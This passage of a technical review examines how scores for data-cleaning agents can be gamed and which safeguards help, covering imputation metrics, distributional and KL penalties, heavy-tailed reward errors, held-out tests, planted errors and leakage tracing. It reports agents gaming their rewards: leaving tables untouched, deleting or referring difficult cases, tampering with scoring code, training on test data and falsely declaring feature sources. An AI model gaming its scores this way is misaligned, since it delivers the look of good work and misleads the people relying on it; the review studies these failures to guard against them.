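The usual way to test imputation is to hide some known values, fill the gaps, and compute the root mean square error (RMSE) between the imputed values and the hidden ones. This measure favours imputed values that vary too little.

Suppose that half the people with a certain age, job and city earn 20,000 and the other half earn 60,000, and that some of their incomes are missing. If an agent fills every gap with the average, 40,000, each filled value is wrong by 20,000, so the RMSE is 20,000. If it picks 20,000 or 60,000 at random, half the filled values are right and half are wrong by 40,000, which gives an RMSE of about 28,300. The random picks reproduce the true distribution, but filling with the average has the lower RMSE, even though nobody in the group earns 40,000 and the filled values no longer vary.

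In general, the variance of a column is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within the groups

Squared error is minimised by filling each missing value with the conditional mean, which is the average for rows that match in the other columns. This keeps the variation between groups of matching rows but removes the variation within them. A random draw from the right group keeps both, but its expected squared error is twice as large. *Imputation Scores* (2021) criticises RMSE because it ranks conditional means above draws from the correct distribution. Methods that average similar rows, such as ordinary nearest-neighbour imputation, estimate the conditional mean, and *kNNSampler* (2025) proposes random fillings instead.

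The two kinds of measure can therefore rank methods in opposite orders. *Missing Data Imputation under Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example in which a popular method based on decision trees had a lower RMSE than the paper's own method (1.57 against 1.85), even though it clearly misplaced many of the values it filled in. The tree-based method had a larger Wasserstein distance from the true data (0.40 against 0.28).

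*What Is a Good Imputation Under MAR Missingness?* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with energy distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. In its four examples, energy distance ranked the best method first, while RMSE often ranked the methods in the wrong order. *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?* (2025) also ranks methods by energy distance, partly because the Wasserstein distance takes more computing. These comparisons are partly circular, because they count a method as good if it recovers the distribution.

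Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers*, also examined the effect on downstream classifiers. They hid a quarter or half of the values in three complete datasets, two of them artificial and one containing records of 7,214 intensive-care patients. They filled the gaps with five methods, including the column mean, and compared three kinds of measure. The first kind, which includes RMSE, compares individual cells, and the second compares the distribution of each column. The third, which the paper introduced, compares whole tables. It builds on the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the rows onto many lines and computes the ordinary Wasserstein distance along each.

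The common measures tended to give better scores to filled-in values that matched the true distribution poorly. These scores were also uncorrelated with how well a classifier performed on the filled data, whereas measures of distribution were correlated with it. A classifier trained on badly filled data sometimes still predicted well, but Shadbahr and colleagues found that such classifiers gave false importance to some columns, which would mislead a doctor who used the model to learn which measurements matter.

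All these studies measured the distance to a complete table whose hidden values the researchers knew. A cleaning agent has only the values that are present. Matching their distribution is a good substitute when values go missing at random, but not when, for example, older people are less likely to give their age.

### Why staying close to a baseline limits gaming

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) offer a general argument for such penalties. They suggest that people choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they already know. In a traffic simulation, for example, a high average speed is a fair sign of short journeys when people drive normally. An agent controlling some of the cars to maximise average speed blocked the slip roads, so the motorway traffic moved freely but the cars on the slip roads never arrived.

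Laidlaw and colleagues call the known behaviour the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, and ending with a lower true reward than that policy achieves. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true gain:

G ≥ (1 / r) × [ g − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

G is the gain in true reward over the base policy, g is the gain in proxy reward, and r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. Both gains are in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the base policy's, and it grows quickly if the agent often does things the base policy rarely does.

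Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, so the square root is 0.3. If the proxy has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125. If the proxy has risen by only 0.2, the lower bound is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen. The factor √(1 − r²) is the sine of the angle between proxy and goal, which also sets the threshold in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule.

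They tested penalties on five tasks. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better, and the last column uses the chi-squared penalty.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
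| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Without the penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in every task, and with it the agent did better. But the last column shows results for the best of several penalty weights, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose a weight that way.

The penalty's effect also depended on what it measured. On insulin dosing, penalising differences in the agent's individual actions gave no improvement over the base policy. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy in its actions, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The penalty that worked also measured differences in the states the agent reached. The equivalent in data cleaning is to compare the finished table with the original reference, because a penalty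 that compared each step only with the previous one would let many small edits add up.

The argument applies best to data cleaning when the base policy is a trusted cleaning method, such as the pipelines a data team already uses. The team could check the results of a sample of those pipelines, estimate how well the score tracks real quality among them, and penalise an agent for choosing pipelines the team would rarely use.

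A penalty on the data's distribution is a looser match for Laidlaw and colleagues' argument, because it measures how much the table has changed, not how unusual the agent's choices were. The match is closest when the reference is a verified dataset on which someone has also checked the score. If the reference is the dirty table, the baseline is no cleaning at all, so even a perfect match would guarantee only a result no worse than leaving the table alone. The theorem also requires the agent to do nothing that the base policy never does. But a correct repair often adds a value that the dirty column never held, as when someone replaces Webb's age of 999 with 99, and the penalty treats that repair the same as damage of the same size.

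## When does a distributional penalty fail?

A cleaning agent can always avoid a penalty for changing the data by leaving the table unchanged. Doing so scored highest on two of Berti-Equille's rewards for L2C-TFM.

### When doing nothing scores highest

Berti-Equille's R4 has the same ingredients as R3, but its penalty weight is five times as large:

R4 = 0.70 A + 0.20 r + 0.10 Q − 0.50 W

As in R3, A is a random forest's accuracy and W is the drift from the dirty table. R6 contains only penalties:

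R6 = 1 − (0.30 d₁ + 0.25 d₂ + 0.20 d₃ + 0.15 d₄ + 0.10 d₅)

Each d measures one kind of change from the dirty table on a scale from 0 to 1. In order, they measure the Wasserstein distance and changes in the shape of each column's histogram, the correlations between columns, the variances and the skewness.

An untouched table has a value of 0 for all five, so R6 gives it the maximum score of 1. The pipeline with no steps therefore won on R6a, which uses distortion alone, and it also won on R6b, which adds accuracy. TabPFN v2's accuracy on these untouched tables ranged from 0.35 to 0.91. Under R4, the pipeline with no steps won on seven of the ten datasets.

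A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose 15 per cent of the values are missing from a table whose columns all follow a bell curve, and the agent fills the gaps with column means. Q rises by 0.15, which adds 0.015 to R4. If W is measured in standard deviations, the step also shifts each column's distribution by about 0.12, which lowers R4 by 0.06. The forest's accuracy would have to rise by more than six percentage points for R4 to increase overall. Under R3, the same step adds 0.03 and subtracts 0.012, so R3 rises even if accuracy stays the same.

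Leaving the data uncleaned was a reasonable choice in this experiment, since it scored within 0.002 of the best search on held-out rows. But R6 would also give the maximum score to an uncleaned table that lists every tenth customer's age as 999.

Sometimes an agent should change very little. Dasu, Loh and Srivastava (2014), in *Empirical glitch explanations*, warn that quality rules can flag large amounts of legitimate data. Their method briefly describes what the flagged records have in common, which helps to identify the legitimate ones. In two real examples, they reclaimed over 99 per cent of the flagged data and kept distortion close to zero. Distortion would have been just as low if the data had been wrong and nobody had corrected them, so low distortion alone could not have justified keeping them.

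One solution is to decide, before looking at the distance, how much cleaning the data need. When Dasu and Loh cleaned none of their time series, they got no distortion and no improvement. For users who must clean everything, they recommend the strategy that removes the most errors with the least distortion and cost. Similarly, Prokoshyna and colleagues' method makes the rules compulsory and uses distance only to choose between repairs. The empty pipeline then can't score best unless the table already obeys the rules. But someone has to write rules that catch the errors, and a rule that only forbids blanks would still allow invented values.

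### When the reference is wrong

Dasu and Loh measure distortion from the original data because they treat those data as a proxy for the process that produced them. That proxy is poor when the errors are systematic. If a thermometer reads 3 degrees too high all year, the correct repair subtracts 3 from every reading and moves the distribution by 3 degrees. Adding 3 degrees instead doubles the error but receives the same penalty.

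The penalty is largest for repairs that shift many rows in the same direction. In the hotel data with ten days added to every 2016 lead time, the correct repair would move the column's distribution by five days if half the bookings came from that year. Correcting a ten-day error in one of 1,000 rows would move it by at most 0.01 days.

Pirhadi and colleagues found that a better cleaner can change the data more. They planted errors in a dataset, cleaned it with OTClean and with an established system called Baran, and repeated this 100 times. Models trained on OTClean's output usually improved more, although OTClean moved the data slightly further from the dirty version. They explain that OTClean had moved the data closer to the clean version. The test favoured OTClean because the planted errors broke the kind of rule it enforces.

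Berti-Equille tested whether a clean reference would work better than the dirty data for measuring how far cleaning had shifted a table. The reference was based on TabPFN v2, which was trained on synthetic tables and so has a built-in prior over what data look like. The generator of those tables was unavailable, so Berti-Equille approximated it with randomly generated neural networks. Each cleaned table then had two distances, one from the dirty data and one from the approximated clean distribution.

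The diagnostic covered 13 datasets and eight random seeds, or 104 groups of pipelines. Within each group, Berti-Equille calculated rank correlations, which show on a scale from −1 to 1 how similarly two measures rank the pipelines.

| Distance | Correlation with the change in macro-F1 | After controlling for the other distance |
|---|---|---|
| From the dirty data | −0.171 | −0.063 (not significant) |
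| From the assumed clean distribution | −0.177 | −0.116 (p = 0.019) |

The two distances had a correlation of 0.50, so pipelines that changed the data more also tended to move them further from the clean distribution that the model assumes. Berti-Equille suggests that this is why rewards with a drift penalty favoured doing nothing, since the available cleaning steps overshot that distribution and the dirty data were already closer to it.

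When Berti-Equille controlled for each distance in turn, only the distance from the assumed clean distribution still predicted macro-F1. But all these correlations are very weak. Squaring −0.116 gives 0.013, so this distance accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the pipelines' ranks that the other distance leaves unexplained. The gap between −0.116 and −0.063 is also small, and the fact that only one of them is significant does not show that they differ.

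Using the clean-reference distance as a reward worked badly. On imbalanced datasets with wrong labels, pipelines chosen by this distance had an average macro-F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.65 for those chosen by macro-F1 on validation rows. Validation-chosen pipelines beat no cleaning by 0.041, which puts no cleaning at about 0.61, so choosing by distance seems to have been worse than leaving the data alone. The weak correlation across ordinary pipelines was not enough to make the distance a good target. The assumed clean distribution also describes synthetic tables in general, so a hospital's correct records could lie far from it.

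A reference from the same source as the data may work better. Dasu and Loh suggest using historical data known to be good or, failing that, the cleanest part of the current dataset. In their experiment, the cleanest part was the antennas whose series had less than 5 per cent each of missing values, inconsistencies and outliers.

A distributional penalty can introduce bias whether its reference is antennas with few outliers or historical data. Antennas with few outliers may be in quiet places, so a penalty based on them would discourage an agent from keeping real surges in traffic at a stadium. Historical data become a poor reference when conditions change. If incomes have risen by 10 per cent since the reference was verified, the penalty favours cleaning steps that lower the recorded incomes.

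### Choosing the weight

Even with a good reference, someone has to choose how heavily to penalise distance from it. In the smoothing example, a penalty weight of λ makes the agent stop at w = λ / (1 + λ). The table shows the results when the true values and the noise both have a variance of 1. Without cleaning, the mean squared error is 1.

| Weight λ | w | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
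| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

A penalty weight that is off by a factor of two does little harm, but one that is off by a factor of ten in either direction loses two-thirds of the possible improvement.

The right weight depends on how much of the variation is real. If the true values have variance S and the noise has variance N, the error is

(1 − w)² S + w² N

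This is lowest at w = S / (S + N), and the agent stops there when λ = S / N, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance. But the readings give only the sum, S + N. If the total variance is 2, the signal and noise variances could both be 1, in which case λ should be 1, or they could be 1.6 and 0.4, in which case λ should be 4.

A weight that suits one sensor can make another sensor's readings less accurate. With the better sensor, whose noise variance is 0.25, a weight of 1 gives an error of 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the uncleaned readings. A little outside information would solve the problem here. If an engineer puts a second identical sensor beside the first, half the variance of the difference between their readings is the noise variance.

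Laidlaw and colleagues derive a similar rule for their penalty, which uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence:

λ = σ √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, and r is again its correlation with the true reward. The weight should be 0.87σ if r is 0.5, 0.60σ if r is 0.8, and 0.31σ if r is 0.95. Users can measure σ, but they can't calculate r without checking true quality on a sample.

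The square root never exceeds 1, so a cautious user can set λ to σ without knowing r. Any policy with a positive penalised gain then also improves the true reward, provided that r is above zero. However, the agent may find no such policy and stay with the base policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, penalties on the states an agent reached worked over a wider range of weights than penalties on its individual actions, so penalising states can reduce the need to choose the weight precisely.

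A distributional penalty can fail even when the true distribution is known. In the smoothing example, the cleaned readings match the true distribution when w is 0.71, because their variance is then 1. But the mean squared error at that setting is 0.59, while the agent could reach 0.50 with w = 0.5.

The better setting depends on the use. Suppose an alarm should sound when the true value is above 2, which happens 2.3 per cent of the time. Readings smoothed with w = 0.5 exceed 2 only 0.23 per cent of the time, so the alarm would sound a tenth as often as it should. With w = 0.71 it would sound at the right rate, though not always at the right moments. However, w = 0.5 still gives the best estimate of each individual reading.

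### Shuffled columns

The distance in R3, R4 and R7 compares one column at a time, so shuffling the incomes among all the customers adds no penalty. But almost every customer then has someone else's income, and any relationship between income and age has disappeared.

Joining two tables with one of them accidentally a row out of step has much the same effect as shuffling a column. Filling gaps with random draws from the same column has part of that effect. If age and income have a correlation of 0.6 and an agent fills 15 per cent of the incomes this way, the correlation falls to about 0.51, while the distribution of incomes hardly changes.

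R6 would detect some of this damage, because one of its terms compares correlations. But correlations measure only straight-line relationships. If the death rate is high for both very short and very long hospital stays, the correlation between length of stay and death may be near zero both before and after shuffling.

A joint distance compares whole rows. Suppose half the customers are 25 and earn 20,000, and the other half are 55 and earn 60,000. Shuffling the incomes produces all four combinations of age and income in about equal numbers. Turning the original table into the shuffled one requires changing half the customers' incomes by two standard deviations each, so the joint distance is one standard deviation, although both column distances are zero.

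Joint distances take much more computing than single-column distances. Doubling the length of a single column slightly more than doubles the work of sorting it. According to Pirhadi and colleagues, an exact joint calculation over n distinct combinations of values takes time proportional to n³ log n, so doubling n multiplies the work by more than eight. Ten columns with ten possible values each allow ten billion combinations.

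OTClean therefore uses the Sinkhorn distance, an approximation that spreads the movement of data over many routes and is much faster to compute. Even so, OTClean took about 20 minutes to clean a census table of 48,842 rows, compared with 66 seconds for simpler methods that use no transport distance. The exact version ran out of memory on the same table. Twenty minutes per pipeline would be too slow for an agent that tests hundreds of them. The sliced Wasserstein distance takes less computation. On the customer example, projecting the rows onto a line along which both age and income increase gives a distance of 0.71.

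Anyone who uses a joint distance must also decide how to weigh a change in one column against a change in another. Pirhadi and colleagues got much better results when they penalized likely corrections only lightly than when they used general-purpose measures of similarity. They could do this because they had planted the errors themselves and knew how the noise arose. A joint distance from dirty data also penalizes repairs that remove false relationships in those data, such as a link between postcode and recovery that comes from recording errors.

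### Rare pipelines with inflated scores

A penalty can also be too weak to offset a large error in the quality score. Most of the theory on this comes from chatbot training, where a program called a reward model scores the answers in place of human judges. The usual penalty there is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often the trained model gives each answer with how often a reference model does:

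KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / R(x)]

P(x) and R(x) are the probabilities of answer x under the trained model and the reference. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, sets out what such a penalty leads to. If an agent maximises its average score minus λ times the KL divergence, the relative frequency of two outputs x and y is

P(x) / P(y) = [R(x) / R(y)] × exp[ (score of x − score of y) / λ ]

If the reference produces x and y equally often, the score alone determines which one the agent favours, so the penalty offers no protection if the score ranks them wrongly.

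The penalty discourages rare outputs, but a moderate error in the score can outweigh it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple case that also applies to data cleaning. Suppose the reference is a data team's usual mix of pipelines, and one in 1,000 of them lets the outcome leak into a feature. The leaking pipelines are worth 1 point less than the others, but the score rates them 1 point higher. On a random sample of the team's pipelines, the score would be wrong by only 0.002 points on average.

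The agent picks a leaking pipeline 0.3 per cent of the time with a penalty weight of 1, but 96 per cent of the time with a weight of 0.1. A check on typical pipelines would probably miss the problem, so the team would have no reason to think the lower weight is dangerous.

In this example, a larger weight solves the problem. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail more completely when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed. The paper proves that an agent can then make its average score arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

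The agent does this by occasionally producing an extreme score. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference, and the agent raises that chance to 10/t. Its average score then rises by about 15, whatever t is.

| t | Chance under the reference | Chance under the agent | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 10⁷ |
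| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10⁹ |

The KL divergence shrinks because the agent departs from its usual behavior less and less often. If the extreme scores come from errors, real quality barely changes. By contrast, if the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

Kwa and colleagues do not prove that training would find such a strategy. They also show that a KL penalty can work when errors are light-tailed (extreme ones are very rare, as on a bell curve) and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Under these conditions, relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit.

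Researchers tested two reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked roughly bell-shaped, except for one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score. Using the highest-scoring text they found in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

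Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety, because they may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a variant in which quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score has errors with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose quality lies between −1 and 1, and is exact for the rest. Almost all the highest scores then belong to the middling candidates.

Scores such as completeness and accuracy cannot exceed 1, which rules out heavy tails. But a developer could choose an unbounded score, such as 1 divided by the model's mean squared error. On the house-price data where Learn2Clean reported an error of 2.2 × 10⁻²⁵, that score would be about 4.5 × 10²⁴, compared with 5.7 for the human expert's pipeline. A Wasserstein penalty would not help much, because Berti-Equille's program caps each column's drift at five standard deviations.

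Capping the score removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this creates a new error if extreme values are real, as with the profits of a trading program. In data cleaning, one misplaced decimal point in a company's accounts may matter more than 1,000 misspelt names, and a score that caps the value of each repair would hide the difference.

Another remedy is a penalty that grows faster for rare behaviour. In the table above, the chi-squared divergence rises as the KL divergence falls. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergences, a family that includes a logarithmic version of chi-squared. For a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, they prove that limiting such a divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. The theorem does not guarantee that true quality improves.

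Zhang and colleagues also trained a small chatbot on a reward model's scores and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. Because ordinary scores looked light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Higher-order Rényi penalties kept the two scores closer together. Part of this benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall, because they gave every penalty the same weight and a higher-order Rényi divergence is never smaller than a lower-order one.

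Other researchers try to correct the score instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to err on the low side and reports that a KL penalty, which helped greatly with an ordinary reward model, was unnecessary with this one.

Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend checking the outputs that an optimised agent might produce, with extra weight on rare ones, and correcting the score before the final optimisation. Suppose the earlier example has 100 different leaking pipelines, and each check corrects the score of only one pipeline. By their formulas, about 1,500 checks chosen this way would very probably find all 100. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent would very probably still choose a leaking pipeline at least 73 per cent of the time even after 71,000 checks on the team's usual pipelines. The method assumes the original score is already fairly close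 to true quality, which they admit users typically cannot verify.

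## Which other safeguards work, and at what cost?

A distributional penalty that compares one column at a time misses shuffled incomes, because shuffling doesn't change the column's distribution. A simpler safeguard penalizes the agent for every cell it edits.

### Charging for each edit

Krishnan and Wu added a penalty for edits to AlphaClean's quality function in all three of their main benchmarks. The penalty is the number of characters edited for text, and the difference between the old and new values for numbers. It would apply to the shuffled incomes, since most customers' figures change. But they did not test the penalty's effect separately, so their results don't show how much it helped.

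The penalty for changing a value favours the smallest correction, which may not be the right one. Suppose a rule requires ages between 0 and 120. Replacing Webb's 999 with 120 then carries the lowest penalty, 879, while the likelier corrections, 99 and 9, carry penalties of 900 and 990. If the database stores ages as text, however, deleting one digit carries a penalty of only 1, so the agent picks 99.

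*Time Series Data Cleaning* (2020) explains the reasoning behind penalizing larger changes. People and systems try to keep their mistakes small, so the true value is probably close to the recorded one. The paper acknowledges that errors can be any size, so the smallest change isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

Penalizing a repair by the number of cells it changes, regardless of the size of each change, removes the bias towards small corrections but still leaves ties. *Cleaning data with Swipe* (2024) gives an example in which part of a hospital table needs at least six changes to satisfy seven functional dependencies. Correcting the six real errors satisfies them, but so do several other sets of six changes, which all receive the same penalty.

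*An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (2026) sets a separate price for each kind of edit:

cost = c_b × (values blanked) + c_f × (gaps filled) + c_v × (values replaced)

A user who distrusts invented values can set a high penalty for filling gaps. The user can also exempt fields that a program computes from others, so that correcting a date of birth doesn't incur a second penalty for the age. But the penalty is the same whether the agent fills a gap with −999 or with a careful estimate. In the earlier table of 500 cells, each filled gap raises completeness by 0.002, so the agent fills every gap if the penalty is smaller than that and none if it is larger, however good the estimates are.

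### Charging for lost rows

AlphaClean's tools can't delete rows, but L2C-TFM's outlier step can. The R7 reward therefore squares row retention, so an agent that keeps 80 per cent of the rows earns 0.64 for retention instead of 0.80. Berti-Equille justifies the square on the grounds that the uncertainty of models such as TabPFN v2 is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows, so lost rows hurt most in a small table.

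As a dataset shrinks, each further lost row adds more to the model's uncertainty, but the squared term penalizes the agent less for it. The table uses R7's weight of 0.35.

| Rows kept | Cost with the squared term | Cost with a plain share |
|---|---|---|
| From 100% down to 90% | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| From 60% down to 50% | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| From 20% down to 10% | 0.011 | 0.035 |

The term therefore discourages the first deletions more strongly than those an agent makes after it has already deleted most of the table. L2C-TFM's minimum of ten rows takes effect only when almost nothing is left. A minimum set as a share of the original rows would stop heavy deletion much sooner.

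Being stricter about the first deletions also discourages removing duplicates even more than R3 did. If a tenth of the rows are accidental duplicates, accuracy would have to rise by about ten percentage points for removing them to be worthwhile, compared with two under R3. A user could avoid this by removing confirmed duplicates first and measuring retention against the remaining rows. Berti-Equille did not test the squared term or the ten-row minimum separately, so only arithmetic supports them.

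### Testing on rows the search never used

Charges make some kinds of gaming more expensive, but they don't show whether the finished table is any better. For that, Berti-Equille used a nested test. With 1,000 rows, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 200 rows as the final test.
2. Split the other 800 into 600 for training and 200 for validation, and choose a pipeline by its score on the validation rows.
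3. Refit the chosen pipeline on all 800 rows.
4. Test it once on the 200 rows set aside.

A pipeline that won by luck on the validation rows gets no advantage in the final test. This protection ends once someone uses the final result to choose another pipeline.

The test also needs a no-cleaning baseline. Berti-Equille's best search beat the standard full clean by 3.6 percentage points, but it beat leaving the data alone by only 0.2. Without the baseline, the gain would have seemed to be 3.6 points. Berti-Equille also rebuilt approximate versions of the cleaning searches SAGA and DiffPrep. Compared with no cleaning, the SAGA version changed accuracy by +0.005 and the DiffPrep version by −0.013.

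In another comparison in the paper, cleaning followed by TabPFN v2 averaged 0.815 across 13 datasets, while AutoGluon, an automated model-building system, averaged 0.810. The comparison doesn't include a score for TabPFN v2 on the uncleaned tables, so readers can't tell whether the cleaning contributed anything.

Results from a single split can also be misleading. With one random seed and 15 per cent of values missing, the search that used TabPFN v2's accuracy scored 0.026 higher than mean imputation with rescaling on five datasets. Over eight seeds on the same datasets, the advantage was only 0.002. Calibration also appeared better than with no cleaning on one seed, but was slightly worse over eight.

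Scoring the candidates for one dataset and one type of error took about seven seconds, compared with three to eight hours to train a reinforcement-learning policy. Data is a bigger constraint than computing time. The hepatitis dataset has 155 rows, so its final test has only 31, and a single prediction moves accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. No practical number of repeats will reveal a gain of 0.002 on a dataset that small.

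A nested test also misses any fault that affects both parts of the data. If every hospital record includes the final length of stay, a model that uses this leaked information does just as well on the rows set aside. The test also works only if the agent can't alter the scoring code. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) found in *RewardHackingAgents* that locking this code stopped agents from tampering with the score but not from training on test data. Locking the code also added about 25 to 31 per cent to the median running time.

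### Planting known errors

A held-out test measures predictions, not whether individual cells are correct. To check the cells, researchers can add known errors to a correct table. *Data Cleaning of Data Streams* (2025) did this with two datasets cleaned by hand, adding one type of error at a time and recording every position, so that it could count how many errors the software found and repaired. It did not test mixtures of error types, where the order of the cleaning steps would matter more.

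Berti-Equille planted errors for the same reason. In a naturally dirty table, nobody knows for certain which cells are wrong, so nobody can attribute a change in the results to a particular kind of error.

Most of the effort goes into preparing the correct table. If the people who clean it miss an error, the wrong value is treated as correct, and an agent that fixes it loses marks.

Success on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones, because programs that plant errors usually follow simple rules. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, give examples from BART, a widely used error-planting program. It might turn the film title "Forrest Gump" into "Forrest GumX", or a running time of "142 min" into "142 mix". A real table is more likely to contain the title of a different film, or "Not available" in a column of arrival times.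 A spell checker can repair "GumX" but would not flag a correctly spelled title in the wrong row. An agent rewarded for repairing BART's errors could therefore get a high score by learning to reverse BART's rules.

Planted errors can also fall in the wrong columns. Liu and colleagues compared how planted and real errors were spread across each table, on a scale where 100 means an identical spread. BART scored 35 on flight data and 16 on beer data. Their own generator, a language model trained on labelled real errors, scored 82 and 40.

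They then checked whether error detectors did equally well on the generated errors and on real ones. The table shows the F1 scores of two detectors, Raha and Horizon.

| Dataset | Raha, generated errors | Raha, real errors | Horizon, generated errors | Horizon, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Films | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Companies | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
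| Marketing | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the results agree closely. That is fair for Raha on the film data, but on the marketing data the generated errors made Raha look much better than it was. Even errors designed to be realistic can therefore be misleading about how well a detector works. Liu and colleagues did not run the same comparison with BART's errors, so the gap for simple random errors has not been measured.

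Planted errors are more useful for rejecting an agent than for approving one. An agent that can't repair obvious typing errors is unlikely to do better with subtle ones, but an agent that repairs the obvious ones may still fail on the subtle ones.

### Tracing each feature to its source

Leakage needs a different kind of check, since a leaking column can be accurate in every row. LeakBench's checking program labels each original column 1 if its value is known at the time of prediction and 0 if not. A column that the agent has built gets the lowest label among the columns it came from. A "risk score" that combines age, diagnosis and length of stay therefore gets 0. If the agent doesn't declare where a column came from, the program treats it as unavailable.

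Bao and colleagues compared the tracing program with a filter that looks for forbidden column names. With the original names, both methods caught the leak in all ten runs. The researchers then changed only the names, for example from "length of stay" to "severity_index". The forward-selection procedure still chose all three leaking columns. The tracing program still caught them in all ten runs, but the name filter caught none. The filter also missed a leak hidden inside a combined feature.

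The tracing program made no mistakes on 90 test cases, though Bao and colleagues wrote both the cases and the labels. To test the effect of unreliable labels, they made the program miss a fifth of the leaking columns at random, and at least one leak survived in 60 per cent of runs. A high figure is expected because each run had three leaking columns, and missing any one of them let a leak through.

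The program also accepts the agent's declared sources without checking them, so a submission that falsely listed only permitted columns passed. If the agent writes code, the test software can read the sources from the executed code, which makes a false declaration harder. The program still does not detect leakage from preparation steps, such as rescaling with averages from the whole table, or errors in how the task defines the outcome.

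Bao and colleagues' check requires someone to label every original column as available or not, which is much the same information as the list of forbidden columns they say it doesn't need. For a hospital with hundreds of undated codes, this labelling is probably most of the work. Once the labels exist, a user can remove the unavailable columns before the agent starts. In the LeakBench tests, this gave a slightly better model than dropping the leaking columns afterwards (AUPRC 0.292 against 0.277), perhaps because the agent could look for legitimate substitutes.

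### What agents did with feedback

Bao and colleagues also returned the program's findings to the agent and let it revise its choice. They varied how much the feedback revealed and ran each version three times with qwen2.5:14b, a small model. Every run began with three leaking columns.

| Feedback | Runs that removed every leak | Rounds used | Tokens used for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only another attempt | 0 of 3 | 3 | 804 |
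| A bare warning that the check had failed | 0 of 3 | 3 | 971 |
| The principle: use nothing recorded after the prediction time | 3 of 3 | 1 | 417 |
| The names of the leaking columns | 3 of 3 | 1 | 375 |

The first attempt had taken about 7,400 tokens, and useful feedback added only 5 or 6 per cent to that total. A bare warning used more tokens and achieved nothing. When the feedback stated only the principle, the agent also removed some legitimate columns in two of the three runs. Its average AUPRC was 0.226, compared with 0.261 when the feedback named the columns.

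In the larger August experiment, neither DeepSeek V3 nor GPT-4o leaked in ten runs with this kind of checking and revision, though ten runs are too few to rule out occasional leaks.

The language model's revision was unnecessary, because a fixed program that dropped every flagged column and retrained the model also removed the leak in all ten runs, without using any tokens. Bao and colleagues suggest that revision by an agent might help with problems that a fixed rule can't express, such as a flaw in a written plan, but they have not tested this.

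### Keeping the checks separate

LeakBench makes six checks. It is an automatic failure if any patient appears in both the training and test data, or if any feature comes from after the prediction time. The other four checks cover calibration, reporting results for each hospital, handling unfamiliar cases, and whether acting on the predictions would do more good than treating everyone or no one.

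Bao and colleagues report the six results separately and refuse to add them up, because a total would become a new target. A total or average would also give the same score to models with faults of different severity. One of their test models passed five of the six checks and failed only because its report lacked a table of results by hospital. Some of the small language models also passed five, but they failed the check for leakage, which means they can't run at admission.

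Separate checks can still be gamed one at a time. An agent can pass the hospital check by declaring an approved evaluation method, because the check covers only that declaration. The check on unfamiliar cases gives credit for referring patients to a doctor instead of predicting their risk, so an agent can gain by referring difficult patients, much as it can by deleting difficult rows. In one test, referring 17 per cent of patients raised AUROC on the rest from 0.74 to 0.76. LeakBench therefore gives credit for referral only if the model still covers at least 80 per cent of patients. That limit is a judgement, and the same agent would have received no credit if the minimum had been 85 per cent.

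### Asking people to verify a sample

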